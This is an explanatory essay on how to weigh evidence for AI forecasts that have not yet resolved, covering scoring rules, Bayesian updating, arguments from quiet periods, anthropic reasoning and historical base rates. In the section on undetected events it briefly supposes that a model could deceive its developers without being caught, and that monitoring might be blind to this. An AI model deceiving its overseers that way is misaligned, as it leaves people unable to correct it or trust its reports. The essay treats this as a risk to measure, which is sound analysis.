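# Evidence for AI forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known

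## What makes a forecast about AI hard to test

Many of the most important claims about artificial intelligence (AI) concern things that have not happened. Some people predict that machines will do all human work within a few decades, or that they will bring a long economic boom, mass unemployment or human extinction. Others predict that nothing of the kind will happen. Nobody can check these predictions against the outcome yet, so both sides argue from trends, historical parallels, models, expert opinion, tests of today's systems, and the failure of earlier predictions. The tools for judging such arguments come mostly from probability theory and research on forecasting.

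Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an invitation from the AI Digest, a newsletter, to forecast the coming year in AI. One question concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score rose from 2% to 24% while people were still submitting forecasts, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

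Three quarters of the same people put more than a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) leading to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. HLMI is the survey term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody can say how good that forecast was. Even if it had a date, such as extinction by 2100, most of the respondents would die of other causes before anyone could check it.

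Forecasters say a question resolves when someone can mark the forecast right or wrong by a stated rule. The FrontierMath question had a date, a number and an organisation that publishes the number. Such questions become less useful as scores rise. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a 2026 score of 87% on the three original tiers, which leaves little to forecast. Someone can write a harder benchmark and ask again next year, but the extinction question has no such substitute.

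### Where the difficulty comes from

The most obvious obstacle is time, since someone making a forecast for 2100 gets no feedback for about 75 years. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, don't help much because a bet on a distant question ties up the bettor's money until the question resolves, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND. The alternative is to trust people with good records on short-range questions. Their skill may not carry over to distant ones, since in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument.

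AI forecasts are also hard to test because the events in question lack close precedents. A forecaster can look up how often incumbents win elections, but there is no such record for machines that do all human work. Forecasters can compare these machines with earlier technologies or with earlier false alarms, and the answer depends heavily on which reference class, or group of past cases, they pick.

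Vague terms make forecasts hard to test even over a few months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in AI forecasting, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that at the end of the year AI systems would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra announced that the prediction had failed, but several people objected that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. In the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra calls the prediction ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". Cotra is a careful forecaster and the task was fairly concrete, so a forecast that uses a much vaguer term, such as "extremely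 bad outcome", would probably be even harder to judge.

Tighter rules would make forecasts easier to test, but they also shift the question slightly away from what people care about. Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, has to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by criteria that a judge can check. Most people use AGI to mean something broader, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues think the narrower target is easier to hit, which probably makes the site's forecast dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

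Forecasts also change what people do. Moore's Law began as an observation about the growth of computing power on chips, and the semiconductor industry then planned its research around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If a warning instead frightens governments into taking precautions that work, the disaster does not happen and the person who warned of it looks foolish. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional ("if nobody restricts such systems, then..."), but the forecast then cannot be tested if the condition is not met.

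Finally, some outcomes would leave people unable to act on what they learned, or leave no one alive to learn from them. Cotra put a 0.5% chance on "unrecoverable loss of control" during 2026, meaning that AI systems operate outside any human control and even a highly coordinated US military effort could not destroy or rein them in. If that happened, any evidence that 0.5% had been too low would come too late to use. Forecasts of human extinction can only be publicly shown to be wrong, since no one would be left to confirm a correct one.

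### Scoring the forecasts that do resolve

Calibration, one of two standard ways to grade forecasts that have resolved, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. In Planned Obsolescence, for example, Cotra listed five tasks that AI systems would probably manage by the end of 2026, from playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old to organising a child's birthday party, with about 80% confidence in each. Good calibration would mean getting about four of the five right. But with only five tasks, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get all of them right about a third of the time if the tasks are independent (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), so five successes would not show that Cotra had been too cautious. The problem is much worse for the 0.5% forecast, because one should expect only one event in 200 forecasts of that kind.

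The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% always gives 0.25. The AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, and it did, for a score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, but the median forecast was only 30%, which scores 0.49. The model autonomy rating rose too, after a forecast of 65%, which scores 0.12. The average is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company's ratings don't prove much. A fourth question was planned on persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category during the year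 and Epoch AI records no result for it.

Neither method is much use for testing forecasts of rare disasters, even once the date arrives. If 2026 ends without a loss of control, Cotra's 0.5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.000025, and a 5% forecast gets 0.0025. The two forecasts differ tenfold on one of the most serious risks there is, but the gap between their scores is tiny compared with the effect of a single ordinary miss on a cybersecurity rating.

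### Weighing evidence before the outcome arrives

Scores come after the fact. To judge a forecast that hasn't resolved, one needs a rule for how far an observation made today should move a belief about the future, and Bayes' rule supplies it. In odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one gave the forecast before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds one should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false.

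The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 4.8 times the figure a year earlier. An example with invented percentages shows how such growth could change a forecast of HLMI by 2040. Suppose someone had given that forecast a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, and thought growth this fast had a 30% chance of happening if HLMI is coming by 2040 and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 2:4 and the probability to 33%. Slower growth would have had chances of 70% and 85%, a ratio of 0.82, which would have lowered the probability from 20% to 17%.

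A sceptic might think that fast growth was just as likely without HLMI on the way. The sceptic's ratio would then be 1, and the 20% would stay at 20%. Both people accept the same revenue figures, but they disagree about how likely such growth would be if the forecast were false. Arguments about AI evidence very often depend on that probability, which people seldom state. Yarrow Bouchard took roughly the sceptic's position in a May 2026 comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Bouchard argued that the revenue growth so far is compatible with several explanations. That is true, but the growth could still favour one of them, because an observation can be compatible with two explanations and twice as likely under one.

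An observation supports a forecast only if it was more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. For example, in the 2025 survey, the forecasters' median date for HLMI was 2030, and their benchmark forecasts turned out about right. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI later than 2030 did about as well on the same questions, so the year's results do little to show which group is right about HLMI. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that some people expect benchmark scores to climb fast but HLMI to arrive late, because they doubt that the scores measure progress towards it.

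### Capability, deployment and effect on society

Some disagreements between forecasters disappear once they say what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once an AI system has it, probably first inside the company that built the system. Deployment begins when people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. The effect on society begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

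Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right. If the labor market had barely changed by 2032, that would be no evidence against the researcher, who made no claim about jobs. Similarly, a highly capable system in a laboratory in 2030 would be little evidence against the economist.

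History is only a rough guide to how long the gaps between the stages last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. The 2025 survey results show signs of both speed and delay. Forecasters guessed far too low on revenue but too high on public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

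People can also easily mistake a high benchmark score for ability at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results. Forecasts about scores, ability at real work and employment therefore need to be resolved separately. Labelling each forecast by type won't remove all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when the definitions are fixed.

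### The dispute over the word "evidence"

Part of the remaining difficulty is disagreement about standards. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one whose practitioners do not yet agree on what counts as evidence. A 2026 argument on the EA Forum fits this description fairly well.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post from January, argues that predictions of imminent AGI rest on stories, on improvised models with made-up inputs, and on "evidence mismatch", which means using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. Its main example of mismatch is the work of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled human would need. METR's tasks come from a limited domain, mostly programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.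 The post argues that fast progress on these tasks is no evidence of progress elsewhere, or even in everyday programming. It calls for evidence in the sense of evidence-based policy, meaning rigorous studies that bear directly on the claim and have survived scrutiny and replication, though not necessarily peer review before publication.

One commenter agreed that believers in short timelines had often overrated their methods, but asked what neutral criterion should determine what counts as "evidence". The commenter noted that peer-reviewed fields have had replication failures too, and that medical researchers learn from mice and cell cultures, which don't exactly reproduce human disease. The commenter also rejected the idea that one side carries a special burden of proof, since keeping the status quo is also a decision that someone has to make with the available information. The post's author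 replied that money not spent on AI risk can go to causes with well-tested benefits, so the choice isn't between acting without evidence and doing nothing.

That reply is sound, but it concerns only where to spend money, not whether METR's measurements should change anyone's probability. A weak study can shift a probability slightly without justifying a large grant. In terms of Bayes' rule, "evidence mismatch" is the claim that a likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is often a good objection, and a critic can make it precise by describing how the same measurements would have come about if the forecast were false. People who favor a strict standard reasonably worry that without one, anything could be called evidence. The likelihood ratio already addresses most of this worry, because an observation that is equally likely whether the forecast is true or false should not change the probability.

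*Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence* (TFD, 2026) argues that accusing someone of this is unclear. It may mean that the evidence does not lead to the conclusion, that a theoretical argument is wrong, or that the other person has offered no reason at all, which is rare. Whichever is meant, the conversation promptly turns to what counts as evidence, and the original question gets lost.

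By May the positions had become sharper. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quoted the critic Witkin, who, when asked how far METR's graph should move people's views, answered that "the proper update is zero". That is a much stronger claim than "not much", because it requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning the graph was equally likely to look as it does whether or not advanced AI was near. Measurements can be that bad, but a critic has to show that these are, and a narrow set of tasks or a missing replication doesn't show it on its own.

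## Arguments from what has not happened

Many arguments about AI start from something that has not happened. No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of the worst warnings, and American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Sceptics take such facts as a sign that the warnings were wrong. Those who gave the warnings often reply that it is too early to tell.

How strongly an event's absence counts against a forecast depends on how likely the forecast made the event by now. Suppose one person expected AI to cause mass unemployment by 2026 and another expected it by 2045. Low unemployment today is strong evidence against the first forecast and almost none against the second. Under Bayes' rule, "nothing has happened so far" is an observation like any other.

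### Three quiet steps

Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* works through an example. As the United States gave Ukraine more and more powerful weapons, some people worried that one of them would provoke Vladimir Putin into nuclear escalation. No nuclear escalation followed the HIMARS rocket launchers, the ATACMS missiles or the F-16 fighter jets. Some commentators concluded that the worriers had been wrong and that the US should escalate as much as possible.

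Alexander compared a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% chance of Putin launching a tactical nuclear weapon with a theory that the chance is zero. Three new weapons in a row without a launch have a probability of 0.98³, or 0.941, under the 2% theory and 1 under the other. The commentators treated the absence of a launch as a refutation of the 2% theory, but someone who began with even odds should move only to odds of 0.941:1, which lowers the theory's probability from 50% to 48.5%.

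The same evidence would have counted much more heavily against a theory that predicted a higher risk. If the worriers had put the chance of disaster at 50% per weapon, the probability of three steps without a disaster would have been only 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the probability of their theory would have fallen from 50% to about 11%. It would take 103 such steps to lower the probability of the 2% theory by the same amount. A 2% risk per step is still serious, because it adds up to slightly more than an even chance of disaster over 35 steps.

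How much a quiet period counts against a warning depends on how strong the warning was. Alexander also describes Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. Suppose a listener puts the chance of this at 0.00001% per Republican term, Penny puts it at 90%, and the listener thinks the two of them are equally likely to be right. The listener's combined estimate starts at about 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to about 0.09%, because if Penny were right, three such terms would have had only a one in a thousand chance.

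The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of good outcomes. Someone who gives each new AI model an even chance of setting off an economic boom loses just as much credibility after three models without a boom.

### Counting trials without a theory

Often nobody has stated a hazard rate, and all that people have is a count of quiet trials. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at

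(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After 30 trials, that is 1/32, or about 3%. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if every hazard rate between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely at the start. Trials without the event make low rates more probable, and the average rate, weighted by these updated probabilities, is 1/(n + 2).

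The "rule of three" gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If the hazard rate is p, the probability of n quiet trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a quiet record would be even less likely. For 30 quiet trials the limit is about 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of this rule, as some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

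Neither rule is as neutral as it looks. Laplace's starting point gives a 50% chance that the hazard rate is above one half, which is far too high for most rare events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that statisticians use several supposedly uninformative starting points, which give very different estimates when the event has never occurred. After 30 trials without the event, the commonly used Jeffreys prior gives a 1.6% chance that it will occur on the next trial, about half of Laplace's figure.

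Real background knowledge can matter even more. In one example, a contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. If the doctors instead start by assuming that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the limit is 0.11%. Both calculations use the same clean record, so the difference comes almost entirely from what the doctors knew beforehand. Advanced AI has no older counterpart with a known rate of harm, so people with different starting assumptions can reasonably disagree about its risk by a factor of ten or more, even given the same record of no incidents.

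Using the upper limit as the estimate is not always the cautious choice. James Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she really had the disorder, while using the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The higher false-alarm rate therefore made the danger to her look smaller. Similarly, people who assume, out of caution, that software monitoring AI systems for misbehaviour has a high false-alarm rate could find the first real alarm easier to dismiss.

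Both rules also assume that the trials are alike. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Thirty AI models, each more capable than the last, do not meet this condition, although thirty similar operations by one surgeon come close.

### When each trial is riskier than the last

Alexander illustrates the problem with an experimental drug. A patient takes 100 mg against a doctor's advice and is fine. The doctor says not to go higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is fine each time. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

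After three safe doses, Laplace's rule would have put the risk of the next one at 20%, down from 25% before the third. But nobody had tried 1,000 mg, and three smaller doses can't settle whether it is safe. Alexander, who compares larger AI models to larger doses, thinks people made the patient's mistake in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Critics said that safety advocates had worried about models that took 10²³ calculations to train, then 10²⁴, and were now worrying about 10²⁵, although the earlier models had turned out to be safe.

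Safe trials can even raise the estimated risk of the next one. Suppose the doctor is certain that the drug becomes lethal somewhere between 0 and 1,000 mg, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the ten 100 mg steps. The first step has a 10% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives five steps, the threshold must lie in one of the remaining five, so the sixth has a 20% chance. If the patient survives nine, the tenth is certain to kill. Under Laplace's rule, the same record would lower the estimated risk after every safe trial, because the rule assumes that the trials are alike.

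But that difference needs an argument, and people dispute it in the case of AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that practice makes each step safer, because defenders who have learned to stop misuse of one generation of models, and who have many such models of their own, can probably stop a single more powerful one. Another commenter doubted that this would work if the gap in power were large enough. If the first commenter is right, a record without disasters is more reassuring than Laplace's rule would suggest.

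The strength of the drug example also depends on which harm it is used to predict. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, which is hard to deny. But although a drug must be lethal at some dose, nobody has shown that AI must cause human extinction at some level of capability. The drug example is a good reason to keep testing more capable models, but by itself a weak reason to expect extinction.

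### Warnings that can never fail

Several Astral Codex Ten readers pointed out an obvious weakness in the drug argument. Satya Benson asked how much of the drug the patient would have to take, and how many times, before the doctor admitted that it was harmless. Another reader compared warnings about AGI to the biblical line about the day and hour that no man knows. If people take every year without disaster to mean only "not yet", they would keep giving the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so its repetition would not be evidence either way.

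One reader answered Benson with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely to fall on any of the next 1,000 days. One day without the event should barely change that person's confidence. After 500 such days they should still be 98% sure, but after 990 they should be only about 50% sure, because an event that was going to happen had only a 1% chance of taking this long.

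Over the same period, the chance that the event happens the next day rises from about 0.1% to 5%. So it can make sense to grow more worried that the event will happen tomorrow while becoming less sure that it will ever happen. Both attitudes follow from the same calculation, although people who hear both may suspect bad faith.

This reasoning works only because the person committed to 1,000 days. Without that limit, the 990th quiet day would count no more against the prediction than the first. Actuarial tables supply the limit for human lifespans. A reply in the same discussion notes that Fidel Castro living to 110 would barely have raised the chance that he was immortal, but if he had reached 150, one would have to start taking the idea seriously. There is no such table for AI, and it isn't clear whether to measure progress towards the danger in years, computing power or training data. Another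 reader observed that the mathematics is the same once somebody picks a measure.

A warning should therefore come with a date, a threshold or a probability. The doctor could have said, "I think there is a 10% chance that 500 mg will hurt you, and if 2,000 mg doesn't, I'll accept that I was wrong." The patient would then know how much each harmless dose counted against the warning. Whether the higher doses are too dangerous to try is a separate question, as is the record of failed warnings about earlier technologies.

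A large set of forecasts can give evidence that even low probabilities were too high. Suppose forecasters give 150 independent warnings, each with a 2% probability, and none of the events happens. By the rule of three, the chance of that result would be just under 5% if the probabilities were right, so the forecasters were probably too pessimistic. Warnings without a stated probability can't be tested this way.

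### Events that nobody notices

The Ukraine example is simple partly because everyone would know if Putin used a nuclear weapon. Some of the events predicted about AI are much easier to miss. A model might deceive its developers without being caught, or a company might keep an accident secret, so that it never reaches a public incident database.

If people would notice only half of the events, the earlier theory with a 50% hazard per step gives a 25% chance of a visible event per step and a 42% chance (0.75³) of seeing none in three steps. Seeing none would then lower the theory's probability from 50% to about 30%, compared with 11% if people would notice every event. In general, if the hazard per step is h and the chance of noticing each event is d, the probability of seeing no events in n steps is (1 − hd)ⁿ.

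This calculation treats each event as having its own independent chance of being detected. That may overstate how strongly a quiet period counts against the theory, because the same blind spot could hide every event. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current monitoring works perfectly and a 50% chance that it cannot detect such events at all. Under the theory, three apparently quiet steps then have a probability of 56%, and observing them lowers the theory's probability only to 36%. The table gives the results for longer quiet periods. Every theory starts at 50%, against a rival theory that the event never happens.

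| Theory | After 3 quiet steps | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per step, everyone would notice | 48.5% | 45% | 35% |
| 50% per step, everyone would notice | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 50% per step, people notice half of the events | 30% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 50% per step, even chance that monitoring is blind | 36% | 33% | 33% |

If people miss events at random, a long enough quiet period will still make the theory very improbable. But if the monitoring may be unable to detect the events at all, the theory's probability stops falling at one third, and another thousand quiet steps would not lower it. Only a test of the monitoring would help, such as staging an event to see whether anyone notices. Someone who argues that thirty models have been released and nothing went wrong should be ready to explain who was looking for problems, and how.

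People who believe that harmful events are going undetected should also estimate beforehand how much of the harm would come to light. If they bring up poor detection only after a prediction fails, a lack of reported events can never count against the prediction.

### The missing economic effects

The most widely discussed absence is probably that of large AI effects on economic growth and employment. The American economy of late 2026 looks fairly ordinary in both respects. Output grew at a fast annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports a rate of only 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025. Over the four quarters from the end of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026, output grew by about 2.2%.

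Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A single month like that means little, because monthly changes during 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (chart in Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

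Such totals can't separate AI from everything else, so economists have tried to estimate its contribution. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which nobody had built the new data centers. The construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. Together, the construction and the accompanying stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These effects come from spending. Furman also sees signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

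Federal Reserve staff economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). In analysis mostly dating from June, they found that AI had small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market and small effects on productivity. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI.

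AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, but this counts against few forecasts if most forecasters expected no such effects by now, as Benjamin Todd (2026) claims in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd himself expects fast progress. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also wrote at the time that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Economists who think the effects will take decades certainly expected none by now.

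An ordinary economy in late 2026 is weak evidence for choosing between two forecasters who both expected it. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a believer in AGI by 2030 had given it a 95% chance and an economist who expects slow change had given it 98%. If someone had trusted the two equally, the believer's share of that trust would fall from 50% to 49.2%. If the economist were instead compared with someone who had been 80% confident of mass unemployment by then, and so had given an ordinary economy a 20% chance, that person's share would fall from 50% to 17%. It would fall just as far for someone who had been equally confident of an enormous boom by the same date.

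Critics of short timelines are mostly mistaken when, as they often do, they count the ordinary economy against everyone who expects AGI soon, but they have a better version of the argument. Forecasters who predicted an ordinary 2026 also expected slower AI progress than took place. For example, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. If those forecasters had known how capable and widely sold the systems would be, some of them would presumably have expected larger effects on the economy. The absence of these effects is therefore some evidence that they follow capability only after a long delay, but hardly any evidence that the capability won't arrive.

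If Furman is right that the boom has lowered unemployment by 0.3 points, AI could have destroyed a fair number of jobs without visibly raising the unemployment rate. The rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year to November, but nobody can tell from the total alone whether AI contributed.

Growth figures also remain uncertain for a while after they come out. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised it by 0.9 percentage points. Second-quarter growth was 1.5% in its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and is now 2.2%. Revisions of this size could easily hide an effect of AI of a few tenths of a point, but not mass unemployment or a doubling of the economy. The statistics are therefore strong evidence against very large effects by 2026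 and weak evidence about small ones.

### Disasters that leave no observers

If humans had gone extinct, nobody would be left to notice. One possible reply to "we have survived so far" is therefore that we could not have observed anything else. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) generalizes this reply, claiming that people who estimate risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate the risk of events that leave no observers.

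The main example Ćirković and colleagues use is a volcanic super-eruption. Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. Of the 55 planets that still have people, only five, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger this gap becomes, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence.

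Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards but also applied the idea to technology. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon with much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this record was not reassuring, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

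The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the claim is wrong. Thomas accepts that the 5.5-fold gap is real, but it describes the record survivors will tend to find given the true rate, whereas actual survivors know their record and want to work out the rate. Given that they survived, their record does suggest a true rate higher than the one they observe. But their long survival is itself evidence of a low rate, which the argument for the shadow leaves out, and the two effects cancel. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

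The planets can also illustrate the rebuttal. Another 100 planets might each have only a 10% chance of an eruption, with the same 10% chance of surviving one. Ninety of these have no eruption, and one has an eruption and survivors. Someone who finds no eruption in their planet's past could be on any of 50 high-risk planets or 90 low-risk ones. Someone who finds an eruption could be on any of five high-risk planets or on the single low-risk one. An astronomer watching safely from elsewhere would calculate the same odds, 50:90 and 5:1, from the same records, because eruptions kill everyone on nine tenths of the planets they strike in both groups.

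Thomas makes the point with two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, Jill would still exist but Jack would not. Both study the same geological record. Jill can clearly use it to estimate how often eruptions happen, and since Jack has the same relevant evidence, he should reach the same estimate, even though only Jill could have seen a different record.

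This seems right. If it were not, the theory that each new AI model has a 50% chance of killing everyone would be just as credible after thirty harmless models as before the first. The argument is still open to some dispute because it depends on how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, which philosophers disagree about. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reaches a similar conclusion by treating each person as a random draw from all observers. It starts with equal odds between a world with a 99% chance of nuclear extinction and one with a 10% chance. For people alive after the Cold War, the odds become 90:1 in favor of the safer world.

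Either way, the anthropic shadow hardly affects evidence about smaller accidents. An AI failure that shuts down a power grid or kills a thousand people leaves billions of others to record it. In the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, the gap between an event's true probability and the survivors' estimate disappears as the chance of survival approaches 100%. The absence of such accidents is therefore ordinary evidence, as long as someone would have noticed them. If a theory implies that many such accidents should come before a catastrophe, and careful observers find none, its supporters can't use the anthropic shadow to explain the absence.

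## Historical base rates and past false alarms

When an event has no track record, forecasters usually look at how often similar events have happened. The reliability of this frequency, called the base rate, depends on the choice of reference class, the set of events counted as similar. For a catastrophe caused by AI, people have used wars and famines, earlier inventions, product recalls, and animal species that died out after humans arrived. Their estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%.

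### Counting catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated a base rate for very large disasters. Steinhardt collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labor from Wikipedia's lists, then divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. An event counted if it killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years. Seventeen events qualified: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

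The estimated rate depends heavily on the starting date. Spreading all 17 events over the past 2,000 years would give a rate of less than 1% a year, but chroniclers probably missed many early disasters. A later start would also change the estimate, because the world has been unusually calm since about 1960. Many old death tolls are guesswork, and Steinhardt notes that the wider dataset includes the Taiping Rebellion twice, as a war and as a famine.

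Steinhardt estimates that an event killing 10% of humanity has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over 25 years. This estimate comes from a curve because a rate that low implies only about one such event since 1500, which is too few to estimate the rate directly. For events that kill more than 1% of humanity, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common.

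The curve doesn't fit events of every size. It implies a rate of 20% a year for events that kill 0.1% of humanity, but the recorded rate is 8%. Extending it to events that kill everyone gives one extinction every 5,000 years, which can't be right for a species that has lasted about 300,000 years.

None of the catastrophes in the count came from a new technology going wrong, and Steinhardt takes this as a reason to worry less about AI. But Steinhardt also found that, apart from large natural events, most were caused by either self-replicating organisms that their victims had no defenses against or coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves and might coordinate in very large groups, which few other technologies can do. Steinhardt therefore expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance over 25 years. The 5% has some historical support,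 but the extra 10 points are a personal judgment about how much AI's resemblance to these past causes matters.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for base rates. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If disasters become more frequent as economic growth speeds up, we should expect far more of them per decade now, although Steinhardt doesn't see this in the data so far.

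### The choice of reference class

The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no general rule for choosing the right class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with the same gene mutation. Other doctors might have grouped her differently and given another number. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on such a choice, even the odds for a die. In medicine, at least, doctors can check whether about 87 of every 100 such patients develop breast cancer.

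In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff listed reference classes for superhuman AI and used each to estimate the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070. The table gives the main classes.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
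| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Incidents with AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |

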